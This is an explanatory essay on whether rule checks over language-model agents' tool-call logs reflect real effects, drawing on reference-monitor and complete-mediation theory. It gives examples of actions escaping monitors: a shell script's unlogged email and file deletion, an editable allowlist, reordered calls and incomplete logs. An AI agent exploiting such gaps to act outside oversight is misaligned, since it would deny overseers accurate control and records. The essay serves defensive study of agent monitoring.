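# Complete mediation and what tool-call logs can guarantee about language-model agents

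## Agents, tool calls and the log they leave

A language-model agent is a language model with software that lets it act in a loop. It reads a file, runs a program or sends a message, receives the result and goes on to the next step. Companies use such agents for programming, research and office work. The software normally keeps a log, an ordered record of the actions the model requested and their results. People read these logs to find out what an agent did. They can also check them automatically, for instance with a short program that verifies that every payment in the log has an earlier approval.

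The program establishes a fact about the log. Whether that fact also holds for the mailboxes, disks and bank accounts the agent can reach depends on how engineers built the system, and above all on whether every action of the relevant kind had to pass through the code that writes the log. In computer security, a strict form of this condition has been called complete mediation since the 1970s.

### The loop

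A language model produces only text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, states that the model never runs anything on its own. It emits a tool call, a structured request that names one of the tools the developer has described to it and supplies the arguments. Other software, called the harness, then performs the operation.

The harness first sends the model a prompt with the user's task and a list of the available tools. The model replies with a final answer or a tool call. If it replies with a tool call, the harness extracts the tool's name and arguments, runs the operation, appends the result to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same cycle in OpenAI's coding agent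 Codex and says that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before returning control to the user.

The harness does not always run tools itself, so "the harness ran the tool" may mean only that it passed a request along. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and the developer's software usually gets information about those calls only after they are complete. Codex accepts tools from outside servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to models. Its sandbox, a restricted environment for running commands, covers only the shell tool that comes with Codex. As Bolin notes, the outside tools have to enforce their own guardrails.

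### What an entry contains

Bolin gives an example of what Codex keeps. One item has the type "function_call", the tool name "shell", the arguments (the command `cat README.md` and the directory to run it in) and a call identifier. The next item repeats the identifier and adds the output, here the text of the file. The identifier links a result to its request, and Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes an identifier with the same purpose. The *Gen AI* conventions of OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring data, list much the same fields for a tool call: a name, an identifier, arguments and, if the execution succeeded and returned one, a result.

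For reasoning about logs a more compact notation is handy. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, write the entry at position *i* as

c<sub>i</sub> = (n<sub>i</sub>, a<sub>i</sub>, r<sub>i</sub>, i),

that is, tool name, arguments, result and position. A log, also called a trace, is then a finite sequence ⟨c<sub>0</sub>, …, c<sub>n−1</sub>⟩.

Four fields are few, and a log with too little detail can show that an action happened without letting anyone reconstruct it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that shows a database call but omits the query and the returned data. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve fields per event, including a timestamp, the recipient, an approval identifier and the state before and after. The list came from trying to check rules on recorded runs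 from three public benchmarks, none of which had real timestamps. Approvals were nearly absent too. In AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks that plant instructions in the material an agent reads, none of 6,899 runs contained an approval, because each run has only one user message, at the start, and the user has no later turn in which to approve anything. On τ-bench, where the agent's instructions require it to seek confirmation before it changes data, 52.5% of 1,980 runs contained an explicit permission before the change. A rule about approvals therefore needs a system that records them as events, as the one in the example below does.

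*Agentic process evidence* (2026) lists three places where developers can attach the recorder: hooks, which are notifications that the harness emits at each prompt, call and reply; the harness's own transcript; and a proxy on the path of the calls, which records whatever passes through it. The conversation that the model sees is a poor substitute for any of these sources because harnesses shorten it. When a Codex conversation exceeds a set length, for example, the software replaces it with a smaller list of items.

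*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies of how developers capture, structure and analyse agent logs, and concludes that detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence.

### Requests and effects

From here on, an effect means a change or disclosure outside the agent's own temporary state, such as a changed file, a sent message or a network request. A tool call is a request for an effect. The two usually occur together, but a call can fail to produce the effect it requests, and an effect can occur without a call requesting it. A log of tool calls may therefore differ from a list of effects.

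*Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (2026) points out that a harness may never dispatch a command that the model requested, and may return only part of the terminal output. Its method therefore keeps a second trace, of the harness's own function calls, alongside the record of what the model asked for and received.

A crash can leave it unclear whether a call took effect. *L3M* (2026) describes a harness that stores a record of each call before the call leaves the process, which is about as careful as ordinary logging gets. But the effect and the recording of its result are still separate operations. If the machine fails between them, the log holds a request to send an email but no result, and a reader can't tell from the log whether the email went out.

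The opposite case, where a single request leads to effects that have no log entry of their own, is more troublesome here. This happens routinely with shell tools, because a shell runs whatever command line it receives, and that command line can start programs that start further programs. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that the program doing the work is typically a descendant of the agent's own process, so a monitor that watches only the agent's process misses most security-relevant operations.

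A prudent developer may have good reason to give an agent a shell. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that had only a shell with agents that had a catalogue of single-purpose tools, using two benchmarks of office work. The shell-only agents scored 21.8 to 24.5 percentage points higher on TheAgentCompany, which simulates a software firm, and 4.8 to 7.4 points higher on APEX-Agents, a set of tasks from banking, consulting and law. They also used fewer tokens, the units of text by which providers charge. On TheAgentCompany the median shell call contained four commands. The study's count of tool calls leaves out the operations inside a shell call, and a log with one entry per call likewise doesn't list them separately.

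### An office agent and its four calls

Suppose an office agent has to send a customer a price quote. It has four tools: `read_file` reads a document, `run_shell` runs a command, `ask_approval` sends the user a question and returns the answer, and `send_email` sends a message. The agent's log shows one call to each, in that order.

| Position | Log entry | Events in the world |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | `read_file`: the draft quote | The agent reads the draft |
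| 1 | `run_shell`: a script that checks the totals; result "totals correct" | The script starts, emails a copy of the quote to an outside address, and deletes the draft |
| 2 | `ask_approval`: "Send the quote to the customer?"; result "yes" | The user approves |
| 3 | `send_email`: the quote, to the customer | The email goes to the customer |

Every entry in the log is accurate, but the log records only one send and no deletion, when there were actually two sends and one deletion. This could happen without a malicious model or a forged log. An employee may have written the script years ago, when an outside bookkeeper received a copy of every quote, and added a line to delete old drafts. An investigator could find the second send and the deletion by reading the script, provided nobody had edited it since, but that evidence would come from the disk rather than the log.

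The firm might want to enforce two rules: every external email comes after an approval, and no file is deleted. The log satisfies both, since its only email is at position 3, after the approval at position 2, and no entry is a deletion. But both rules were actually broken, because the script sent its email before the user had approved anything, and the draft was deleted.

### Writing the rules down

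Temporal logic is ordinary logic with added signs for order in time. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, calls it the dominant language for stating what an agent must and must not do. Three of its signs are enough here. Each makes a statement about a position in a sequence of events, with φ standing for any condition:

- □φ, "always φ": φ holds at this position and at every later one.
- ◇φ, "eventually φ": φ holds at this position or at some later one.
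- ◆φ, "once φ": φ holds at this position or at some earlier one.

Many authors write G for □ and F for ◇. With → for "if … then" and ¬ for "not", and with both formulas read from the first position, the two rules become

(1) □(send → ◆approved)

(2) □¬delete

where *send* is true at a position if an email leaves for an outside address there, *approved* if the user grants an approval there, and *delete* if a file disappears there.

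Kekatos and colleagues use rules of the same shape. Their first rule is □∀a (destructive(a) → ◆approved(a)), which means that for every *a*, a destructive action on *a* requires an earlier approval for *a*. They translated recorded runs into sequences of events and used MonPoly, an existing program that checks temporal formulas against logs, to check them against the rules. One run from STAC, a collection of 483 recorded attacks, consisted of a database search, a read, a confirmation and a deletion. MonPoly raised no alarm because the confirmation came before the deletion. Another run contained a data export but no approval, so MonPoly raised an alarm.

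The letter *a* in their formula marks a choice that rule (1) leaves open. Rule (1) accepts any earlier approval, so one "yes" in the morning covers every email that day. A stricter version ties the approval to the message: □∀m (send(m) → ◆approved(m)). In the example, both versions fail in the world because the script ran before the user had approved anything. If the agent had run the script after `ask_approval`, the looser version would have held in the world as well, and the extra email would have violated only the stricter one.

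### Safety properties

Both rules belong to a class that computer scientists call safety properties. The term has a technical meaning, narrower than "safety" in everyday speech: a safety property stipulates that some bad thing never happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made this exact. They treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence σ (a run that ends is padded out by repeating its last state) and a property P as a set of such sequences. Write σ<sub>i</sub> for the first *i* members of σ. Then P is a safety property if and only if, for every σ,

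σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an *i* such that, for every continuation β, σ<sub>i</sub>β ∉ P.

If a run breaks the rule, it does so by some identifiable point, and nothing that happens afterwards can repair it. In the example, the events in the world are a read, the start of the script, a send, a deletion, an approval and a send. The third event breaks rule (1) and the fourth breaks rule (2). The approval, which is the fifth event, cannot repair rule (1) because ◆ does not cover later events.

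By contrast, no finite part of a run can refute the rule "every approval is eventually followed by an email", or □(approved → ◇send), because the email may still come. Alpern and Schneider call this kind of property a liveness property, and they prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The difference affects when rules are checked. Elkoussy and Perez check some rules before each tool call and block the call if it would break one, but they leave "eventually" rules until the run is over.

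Safety properties are also easy to check. *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring* (2012) shows that they are exactly the "always past" properties, those that impose a condition on every finite beginning of the sequence. A checker for one of the office rules can therefore read a log from front to back without waiting for later entries. Havelund and Roşu, in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties*, give an algorithm that turns any past-time formula into such a checker, which runs in time proportional to the log's length.

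A machine with two states, "not yet approved" and "approved", can check rule (1). An approval moves it from the first state to the second, and a send is a permitted move only in the second. In *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986), a violation corresponds to such a machine reading an event for which it has no permitted move. When run on the office agent's log, the machine passes two entries, changes state at `ask_approval` and accepts the email. When run on the events in the world, it stops at the third event.

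The machine and the rule are the same in both runs, and both verdicts are correct for the sequence the machine received. A more trustworthy checker would give the same verdicts. Kekatos and colleagues ran their STAC rules through three independent or formally verified engines, and all of them flagged the same 347 attacks, as correct programs with the same input should. The office agent's violation occurs at an identifiable point, as the definition requires, but that point is inside the script, between two log entries. What must be true of the tools, the programs they start and the place where the harness writes its entries for a verdict on the log to also be correct about what happened in the world?

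## The reference monitor and the rule that every access is checked

The US Air Force faced an older form of this question in the early 1970s, when it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. It needed assurance that none of them could reach data above their clearance, whatever programs they ran. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) sets out the answer of a panel of specialists from universities, industry and government. Its central idea is a check that a program must pass each time it tries to use data, a device or another program.

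### A user who can run programs

Until then, computer security had mostly meant keeping outsiders away from the machine with locked rooms and encrypted lines, and the Air Force cleared every user for the most secret data on the system. Several Air Force commands wanted to admit users with lower clearances or none, and to let them write programs. Anderson therefore assumed a malicious user, someone with legitimate access who runs programs of their own choosing. Locked rooms and encrypted lines don't stop such a user, so the defence has to limit each program's references, meaning its attempts to read, change or run something, to those authorised for the user it runs for.

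Attack tests could not establish that a system checked every access. No known "tiger team", a group assigned to break into a system, had yet failed, and Anderson noted that even a failure would have left the system's security unknown. He estimated that breaking into an unmodified commercial system would cost under $3,000, and that repairing every known flaw would raise the cost only to about $8,000, because he expected at least one undetected flaw to remain.

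In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) call preventing all unauthorised use a "negative kind of requirement". They explain that it is hard to prove a system meets this requirement because the proof must show that the designers anticipated every possible threat. The office firm's ban on deleting files is also a negative requirement.

A defence against a hostile programmer also covers accidents like the office agent's old script, but Saltzer and Schroeder warn that a mechanism that prevents mistakes has little value as protection if a user can deliberately bypass it.

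### The access matrix

Anderson calls anything that can make a reference a subject, and anything a subject can refer to an object. Users and running programs are subjects, while files, devices and programs are objects. A subject can also be an object, since one program may have the right to stop another. The access matrix, which Anderson credits to a 1972 conference paper by Graham and Denning, has a row for each subject and a column for each object. Each cell lists what the subject may do to the object. For the office firm, before the user has approved anything, part of the matrix might look like this:

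| | Draft quote | Price list | Outgoing mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales clerk | read, change, delete | read | use |
| Office agent | read | read | none |

Write M(s, o) for the set of rights in the cell for subject *s* and object *o*. A request by *s* to perform operation *r* on *o* is authorised if and only if

r ∈ M(s, o).

The script that the office agent started runs on the agent's behalf, so it has the agent's row. If something checked the matrix at every reference, the script could not delete the draft, because the agent's cell for the draft lacks "delete". It also could not email the bookkeeper, because the agent's cell for outgoing mail lacks "use". Rule (1) permits emails after an approval, so the user's "yes" would have to add "use" to that cell.

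### The concept and the mechanism

Anderson separates an idea from the thing that carries it out. The reference monitor is the idea that something validates all references by any program, to any program, data or device, against a list of authorised references. The reference validation mechanism is the hardware and software that implements the idea on a particular computer. A mechanism can fall short of the concept, and Anderson gives three requirements for it, each with a reason:

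- **It must be tamperproof.** If someone can alter the mechanism, its decisions are worthless, and so is any security that rests on them.
- **It must always be invoked.** A program that escapes the check can do anything the check would have refused.
- **It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing.** Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases, and there is no basis for certifying the system.

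The US National Institute of Standards and Technology still lists these requirements, almost word for word, as a control in its security catalogue, and CSF Tools' *AC-25* reproduces the text. But the control is not in any of the catalogue's baselines, the default sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, so an organisation that wants a reference monitor has to select the control itself.

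### What follows when the check is suspended

Real systems make exceptions to this check, and Anderson's rule for them is the most useful part of his report for reasoning about agents. If designers suspend the check for a group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus, so they too must be tamperproof and small enough to analyze completely.

Anderson applies this to the HIS 635, a Honeywell computer, and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware had a bounds register, which held the limits of the running program's memory area. A user's program could refer directly only to addresses inside that area, so the register was a simple reference monitor for memory. To read and write tapes and disks, a program called the supervisor, the privileged core of GCOS III. The supervisor was then in effect an extension of that program. Most of the supervisor ran in a state in which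 the hardware suspended the bounds check, so on this description the mechanism was not always invoked.

GCOS III could itself be treated as the mechanism that checks access, since it decides what to do with each request. The check is then always invoked, but the mechanism consists of 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, including supporting software, which is too many for anyone to analyse completely, so the system still fails. Anderson took the successful break-ins as sufficient evidence that it could be tampered with, and he extended the criticism to every other commercial system of the time.

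Anderson explains in the second volume that an operating system has to reach all of memory to do its work, and that most machines had only two states, one with every privilege and one with few. A service routine usually could not identify its caller. If a program asked the supervisor to place incoming data at an address outside the program's own area, nothing stopped the write unless the supervisor's code tested the address. Anderson therefore insists that the check apply to the operating system as well.

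The panel's preferred solution was hardware built around descriptors, small records that specify which objects a program may refer to and how. The Honeywell 6180, which ran the time-sharing system Multics, worked this way. If an operating system's service routines run with the descriptors of the user who called them, the hardware checks their accesses too, and most of the operating system no longer needs an exemption from checking. Only the code that stores authorisations and manages the descriptors still needs one, and Anderson expected this code to be small enough to examine.

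The office agent has the same defect as GCOS III. Suppose its harness blocks any `send_email` call that lacks an approval. Emails sent by the script bypass this check, so by Anderson's rule the script is part of the security apparatus. A single short script could perhaps qualify for that role if someone read it, removed the bookkeeper's line and made the file impossible to edit. But `run_shell` accepts any command, and every program it can start would need the same treatment, including interpreters that execute code the model has just written. The firm must either admit that the check has exceptions or count most of the machine's software as part of the check.

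### The query system

Anderson did think that one kind of system, the query system, could be reasonably secure on existing hardware. Its users can only put questions to a database. The designers would build the reference validation mechanism into the query program to check every reference to the database. This would work only if users had no other facilities and could not use the ones they had for general programming.

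Anderson applies this to the query language. Users may refer to data only by name, never by its location in storage. They may call only the functions the application needs and must be unable to combine them into complex ones. The language must have no direct link to an ordinary programming language. The system should also interpret each query step by step instead of translating it into a machine-code program, which the user could alter before running it. Interpretation keeps users from tampering with the check and ensures that every request goes through it.

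The panel also considered restricting users to Fortran, with an approved compiler and a controlled environment for running the compiled programs. But a Fortran program that writes past the end of an array may be able to store machine instructions as data and then execute them, which would give it more power than the language's designers intended and let it bypass the controls. To prevent this, the system would have to check every array reference, jump and data transfer. The panel thought this was possible but warned that it might be too slow.

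An agent with a fixed set of single-purpose tools is in much the same position as a user who can only submit queries. Adding a shell lets the agent write and run its own programs.

### What the concept leaves out

Even in the query system, someone who builds or maintains the software could insert a trap door, a hidden way to switch the controls off. No check on users can remove this risk. Anderson's remedy was to have cleared people write the security functions in a controlled environment, which means trusting the software's makers instead of the software.

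He also lists what the reference monitor takes for granted:

- The system positively identifies every user at all times.
- Physical measures protect the machine, the terminals and the storage media.
- Communications between users and the system are secure.
- The hardware works properly or tolerates its own faults.

These are serious assumptions for an office agent. If a thief copies the agent's mail password and sends messages from another computer, even a perfect monitor on the agent's machine never checks those messages. Someone who removes the disk and reads it elsewhere also avoids the monitor.

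An access check also does not control what happens to information after it is released. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a tax adviser who receives a client's income details and should not pass them to a firm that prepares mailing lists. They treat control after release as a separate, more demanding kind of protection, and found few computer systems that attempted it.

### Complete mediation

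The always-invoked requirement is also called complete mediation. Saltzer (1974), in *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics*, drew five design principles from the development of Multics, including "Check every access to every object for current authority." A year later, Saltzer and Schroeder expanded the list to eight and gave this principle its name, restating it as "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They describe it as the primary underpinning of a protection system.

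Saltzer and Schroeder apply the rule to startup, recovery after a failure, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation, so a technician who restores an old copy of a file needs authority for that too. The system also needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, because otherwise the check could look up the wrong row of the access matrix. They advise designers to be sceptical of proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check.

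The word "current" in the earlier version matters because remembered results can be out of date. Let M<sub>t</sub> be the access matrix at time *t*. A request at time *t* should succeed only if r ∈ M<sub>t</sub>(s, o). A remembered answer comes from an older matrix, M<sub>u</sub> with u < t, and is reliable only if no one has changed the relevant cell since. Suppose the user approves one email at 9:00, the agent sends it, and the system withdraws the right a minute later. If the mail check keeps its 9:00 answer for an hour, it will allow a second email at 9:30. Saltzer and Schroeder require the system to update stored answers whenever authority changes. Current systems still store decisions for speed. This can also make a log incomplete, because if the software logs only fresh decisions, one entry may stand for many accesses.

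An agent system has complete mediation for a specified class of effects if every effect in that class passes a check point before it happens. A check point is a place where software examines the request and can refuse it. The class must be specified because a system may mediate all outgoing email but no file deletions.

Smith (2012), in *Security Design Principles*, a review of how the 1975 list had aged, calls complete mediation "sensible but obsolete". No single platform now makes the whole decision about an email, for example. A packet filter admits or rejects the network traffic but can't recognise a virus, other servers test for viruses and spam, and the recipient may then verify a signature. This is a good objection to a design with one all-purpose checker, but Saltzer and Schroeder require only that every access be checked, and a chain of filters can meet that requirement if no message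 can reach the mailbox by another path. Spreading the checks across machines mainly makes it harder to establish that every access is checked, because someone has to examine each machine and the connections between them. It also leaves the record of decisions in several logs.

### Conditions that resemble it

A system can have complete mediation without being tamperproof. Suppose every outgoing email is checked against a list of permitted addresses, but the list is a file the agent can edit. The agent can add an address and then email it. Every email is still checked, but the agent controls the result. Saltzer and Schroeder describe the general problem using a user called O'Hara. To find out whether O'Hara could ever read a file, one has to ask whether O'Hara has permission now, can change the permissions, can change who may change them, and so on. The office agent presents the reverse problem.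 Even if engineers made the approval check in `send_email` impossible to alter, the script would still send its email through another program.

A system with complete mediation can still enforce the wrong policy. In Multics, each file had a list of users with their rights, and the first entry that matched the user applied. Saltzer gives the example of a list that denies access to Smith and then grants reading and writing to everyone on Smith's project. If the two entries are swapped, the project entry matches first, and the system checks every read and write by Smith and allows them all, which the owner wanted to prevent. An earlier version of Multics left the order to users, who often made mistakes. Multics later sorted the lists automatically, with specific entries first.

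Under least privilege, another of the 1975 principles, a program should have only the rights its job requires. A backup program has to read every file, so permission to read the whole disk and do nothing else is close to the minimum. If the program reads the disk block by block, beneath the software that checks access to individual files, those checks never happen and its reading of files is unmediated. Conversely, an agent with the right to delete everything on a disk could have far more rights than it needs and still have each use of them checked.

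Observation is the hardest of these to tell apart from mediation, because the two can produce the same log. Suppose two firms' agents send identical emails. One firm sends all its mail through a relay that can refuse messages but is set to accept everything. The other has a recorder that receives a copy of all traffic on the line. Both logs list the same messages, but only the relay mediates, because the recorder has no way to stop a message. If the relay fails, mail stops until someone repairs or bypasses it, whereas if the recorder fails, mail continues and the log has a gap.

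A log can be complete even if the system that keeps it cannot block anything. Complete recording means that every effect of a stated class appears in the log, whether or not anything could have stopped it. The recorder meets this condition as long as it works and misses nothing. A relay that mediated every message but logged only its refusals would not meet it. A check point therefore provides a complete record only if it also logs everything it allows.

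Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of relying on records in place of prevention. They compared the approach to putting an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy file cabinet, which a thief can easily break into but not without leaving damage that reveals the theft. A break-in on a computer usually leaves no physical damage, and a clever attacker can undo the logical damage and the records of it. Smith reports that event logging has nevertheless since become an essential feature of secure systems. Anderson had already asked in 1972 that secure systems be able to record each "direct and induced transaction" on behalf of a chosen user, as a supplement to the reference monitor. The office script's email and deletion would count as induced transactions.

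## When a property of the log is a property of the world

The office firm runs its checker on the log, but it cares about its mail and files. A verdict on the log also holds for the mail and files if four premises are true. Three concern how the harness writes the log, and the fourth concerns the rule.

### The four premises

Let *h* be the sequence of events in the world during a run, and *L* the log. Let *E* be a class of events, such as outgoing emails and approvals. *E* has to include approvals because rule (1) mentions them, even though they are acts by the user and not effects of the agent. Let h<sub>E</sub> be the events of *h* that are in *E*, in their original order, and L<sub>E</sub> the events in *E* that the entries in *L* describe, in the order of the entries.

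- Completeness: every event of class *E* has an entry, and only one.
- Accuracy: every entry that describes an event of class *E* matches one such event, which happened as described.
- Order: the entries stand in the order in which the events happened.
- Scope: whether a sequence satisfies the rule φ depends only on its events of class *E*.

Completeness and accuracy pair off entries and events one to one, and order puts the pairs in the same sequence, so L<sub>E</sub> = h<sub>E</sub>. Scope means that deleting all other events from either sequence leaves the verdict unchanged. With ⊨ for "satisfies",

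L ⊨ φ ⇔ L<sub>E</sub> ⊨ φ ⇔ h<sub>E</sub> ⊨ φ ⇔ h ⊨ φ.

The log therefore satisfies the rule exactly when the world does. The argument holds whether or not φ is a safety property and however the model behaves.

Financial auditors already work with two of these premises: completeness (every event has a record) and occurrence (every recorded event happened). Zhao and colleagues (2026) note that the auditing standard ISA 315 distinguishes the two. Their paper, *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proposes testing statements about agents against records.

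### Removing one premise at a time

Completeness fails in the original example, because the sequence of sends and approvals is ⟨send, approved, send⟩ in the world but ⟨approved, send⟩ in the log. The `run_shell` entry does not count as an entry for the script's email, because it contains neither the email nor its recipient. A gap can also cause a false alarm. If the user approves an email by telephone and nobody records the call, the send appears unapproved in the log. For rule (2), which bans deletions outright, a gap can only hide a violation.

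Tools that check agents' logs tend to assume that the logs are complete. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that translates written rules into logical constraints on the sequence of tool calls and blocks a pending call that would break one. It detected violations with 95.8% recall and 89.6% precision on 152 labelled runs. The paper also states that the component that collects the calls "is assumed complete" and that the monitor cannot see computation inside an opaque script. The monitor would therefore miss an email sent by the office script, however good its constraints were.

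On many benchmarks, it is harmless to assume that the log is complete. AgentDojo's tools are simulated objects in memory, so an agent can act only through tool calls. When Kekatos and colleagues checked rules on recorded AgentDojo runs, the test environment ensured that the logs were complete. On an office machine with a shell, the log may miss some of the agent's actions.

Accuracy fails when an entry describes something that did not happen. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a test suite for tool-using agents, includes among its planned fault simulations the "silent no-op", in which a tool returns success without changing anything. If `send_email` did this, the log would record an email that was never sent, and the firm might believe it had answered a customer. This would not break rule (1), because the approval was real and no email was sent. A false record of approval is worse. If `ask_approval`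 returns "yes" by default when the user does not answer within a minute, the log reads ⟨approved, send⟩ even though the email was sent without approval, which breaks rule (1).

A mail tool that times out, tries again and delivers the message twice may leave only one log entry for the two emails. This doesn't affect either office rule, but if a rule allowed only one quote per customer, checking the log would miss a second quote sent this way.

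The log can also record events in the wrong order. Suppose the model requests `ask_approval` and `send_email` in the same reply and the harness starts both at once. The email leaves while the user is still reading the question. If the harness lists the calls in the order of the model's reply, the log again reads ⟨approved, send⟩, although the actual order was ⟨send, approved⟩. Both events happened and were logged, but the verdict on rule (1) is wrong. Rule (2) does not depend on order.

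A monitor that deliberately delays actions creates the same difficulty. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose et al., 2026) describes a monitor that can hold an agent's request at the edge of a virtual machine while the agent continues with a stand-in result. The paper distinguishes the order in which the agent proposes effects from the order in which the monitor releases them, and states its guarantees for the release order. A log kept inside the agent's harness would follow the proposal order. It could also contain a successful result for a request that the monitor later refused, which would make the log inaccurate.

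Scope is the easiest premise to overlook, because it can fail even when the log is perfect. Suppose every outgoing email has an accurate entry in the right order, but the script uploads the quote to a file-sharing site instead of emailing it. Rule (1) holds in the log and in the world. But the firm wanted no quote to leave without approval, and that rule depends on uploads as well as emails. Schneider (2000) gives the same warning in *Enforceable Security Policies* about a policy that forbids sending messages after reading files. There may be many ways to send a message, some "buried deep within the bowels of the target", and the formal term *Send* has to cover all of them.

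The wording of a rule can also make it depend on events outside the log's scope. The rule "the very next event after an approval is an email" depends on every event that could come in between, including file reads, so a log of only emails and approvals is not enough to check it.

### Two histories with the same log

The four premises are sufficient for a correct verdict but not necessary, since an incomplete log can give the right answer by luck. If the office script had only checked the totals, the log would have been just as short and its verdict would have been true. Zhao and colleagues prove that nobody could know from the log that the verdict was true.

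The model divides the writers of records into two kinds. The audited party, which is the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records. It is assumed to leave out actions sometimes but never to record one it did not take. An independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by another team, is outside the audited party's control and accurately records whatever passes through it. In this model, a world is one complete history of the period, including its records, that fits these assumptions.

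A procedure can read some of the records and judge a claim such as "every external email had an approval" to be "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". Any such procedure is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

If the claim is true in one world and false in another, and a sound procedure reads the same records in both, it must answer "undecidable" in both (Lemma 1). The procedure gives the same answer in both worlds because its input is the same. That answer can't be "supported", which would be wrong where the claim is false, or "contradicted", which would be wrong where it is true, so it must be "undecidable".

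The paper illustrates this with an agent that sends emails *a* and *b* with permission in both worlds. In the second world, it also sends a third email, *c*, without permission, but its log still lists only *a* and *b*. For the office agent, the two worlds differ in the contents of the script, which only checks the totals in one world and also emails the bookkeeper in the other. The four log entries are the same in both.

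Corollary 1 extends Lemma 1 from one pair of worlds to a whole class of audits. Suppose that every world could gain one more violating action without changing the independent records that the procedure reads. Then a sound procedure never returns "supported". If the claim is false in a given world, "supported" is wrong. If the claim is true, there is a second world with one more violating action, which the audited party leaves out of its log. By assumption, the independent records are also the same in both worlds. The procedure therefore reads identical records whether the claim is true or false, and Lemma 1 applies.

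An audit that reads only the agent's own log always meets the corollary's condition. An audit that also reads records from an email gateway still meets it if the claim covers uploads as well, because the gateway doesn't record an extra upload. The result holds whether a temporal-logic checker, a human investigator or a language model reads the log, because the proof depends only on the audit's input.

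The omission need not be dishonest. The office harness recorded every call it handled and still had no entry for the script's email. The argument holds even for someone who trusts the harness completely and treats its log as an independent record of tool calls, because the two worlds differ in what happened inside one of those calls.

The lemma concerns verdicts that must be right in every world that fits the records. One could object that this standard of proof is too high. A firm that has read most of its scripts and found one bad line in a thousand might reasonably think an unapproved email unlikely. The lemma is compatible with that judgment, but any probability estimate needs evidence from outside the records, in this case the firm's reading of its scripts.

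The corollary also gives only a necessary condition, as Zhao and colleagues point out. Adding a gateway removes the obstacle only if no relevant action can go around it. In their table of common claims, they note under "Every external action is logged" that even good records cannot show that no action bypassed every recorded path. A longer log or a second one cannot establish completeness alone, so establishing it requires knowing how engineers built the system.

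### Enforcing a rule while the agent runs

So far the checker has read a finished log. A firm may prefer to run the same checker during the task, giving it each action just before the action happens. Schneider asks which policies such a monitor can enforce if it can only watch the program's steps and stop the program. Monitors of this kind include firewalls, reference monitors and most of the enforcement mechanisms in operating systems and hardware.

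Three limits follow from those powers. Write p(σ) for "the monitor accepts run σ".

1. The monitor sees one run at a time, so a policy must be a condition on single runs. "Outgoing emails reveal nothing about the confidential price list" fails this test, because whether an email reveals a price depends on what the agent would have written had the price been different.
2. The monitor cannot see the future. If a finite beginning τ is unacceptable, the monitor has to stop the program there, since the program might end at that point and never put things right. Hence ¬p(τ) ⇒ ¬p(τσ) for every continuation σ.
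3. The monitor has to reject a bad run after finitely many steps: ¬p(σ) ⇒ ¬p(σ<sub>i</sub>) for some *i*.

Together these conditions describe a safety property. A monitor that can only watch and halt an agent can enforce only safety properties. It can enforce both office rules, but it cannot enforce "every approval is eventually followed by an email", because stopping the agent cannot make it send one.

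Some safety properties cannot be enforced by a monitor. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait longer than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property, with an identifiable moment of violation, but a monitor cannot prevent the violation because it cannot stop time.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) generalizes that exception by distinguishing controllable actions, which the monitor can prevent, from actions that it can only observe. In one of the paper's examples, at least three time units must pass between a failure and the next login. The monitor cannot prevent failures or stop time from passing, but it can enforce the rule by refusing the login. It cannot enforce a rule that every request must receive a delivery within three time units, because the violation occurs when time runs out, which the monitor cannot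 prevent.

Rule (1) requires the office system's monitor to mediate sends, so that it can refuse an email. For approvals, the monitor only needs an accurate record in time for the decision.

All of this depends on the monitor's input, which Schneider requires to be "both correct and complete." He describes complete mediation as "one way" to meet that requirement. The program must also be unable to alter the monitor's state. If the input is incomplete, the theorem still applies to the steps the monitor receives, but those steps don't include the script's email.

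### Suppressing and inserting actions

A monitor can do more than halt a program, and *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) describes four kinds. A truncation automaton can only halt the program, like Schneider's monitors. A suppression automaton can also drop single actions and let the program continue, while an insertion automaton can also add actions of its own. An edit automaton can do all of these.

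They require any enforcement to be sound, meaning that the actions that come out always obey the rule, and transparent, meaning that a run that already obeys the rule keeps its meaning. How much the extra powers gain depends on how strictly one reads the transparency requirement.

On the strict reading, the monitor must let each action of a good run through before it considers the next. Under this requirement, if the program may attempt any sequence of actions, all four kinds of automaton enforce exactly the safety properties, because a monitor that alters an unacceptable beginning also alters every good run that starts the same way.

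On the looser reading, the output only has to be equivalent to the original run, and an edit automaton can enforce any property of finite runs. It holds back every action until the sequence so far obeys the rule, then releases them together. The paper's example is a market in which a customer who takes apples must pay for them, in either order. Taking the apples breaks the rule only until the payment arrives, so this is not a safety property. If the customer takes the apples first, a monitor that can only halt must either allow a possible theft or stop what may be an honest purchase. An edit automaton withholds the apples until the customer pays, then releases the apples and the payment together.

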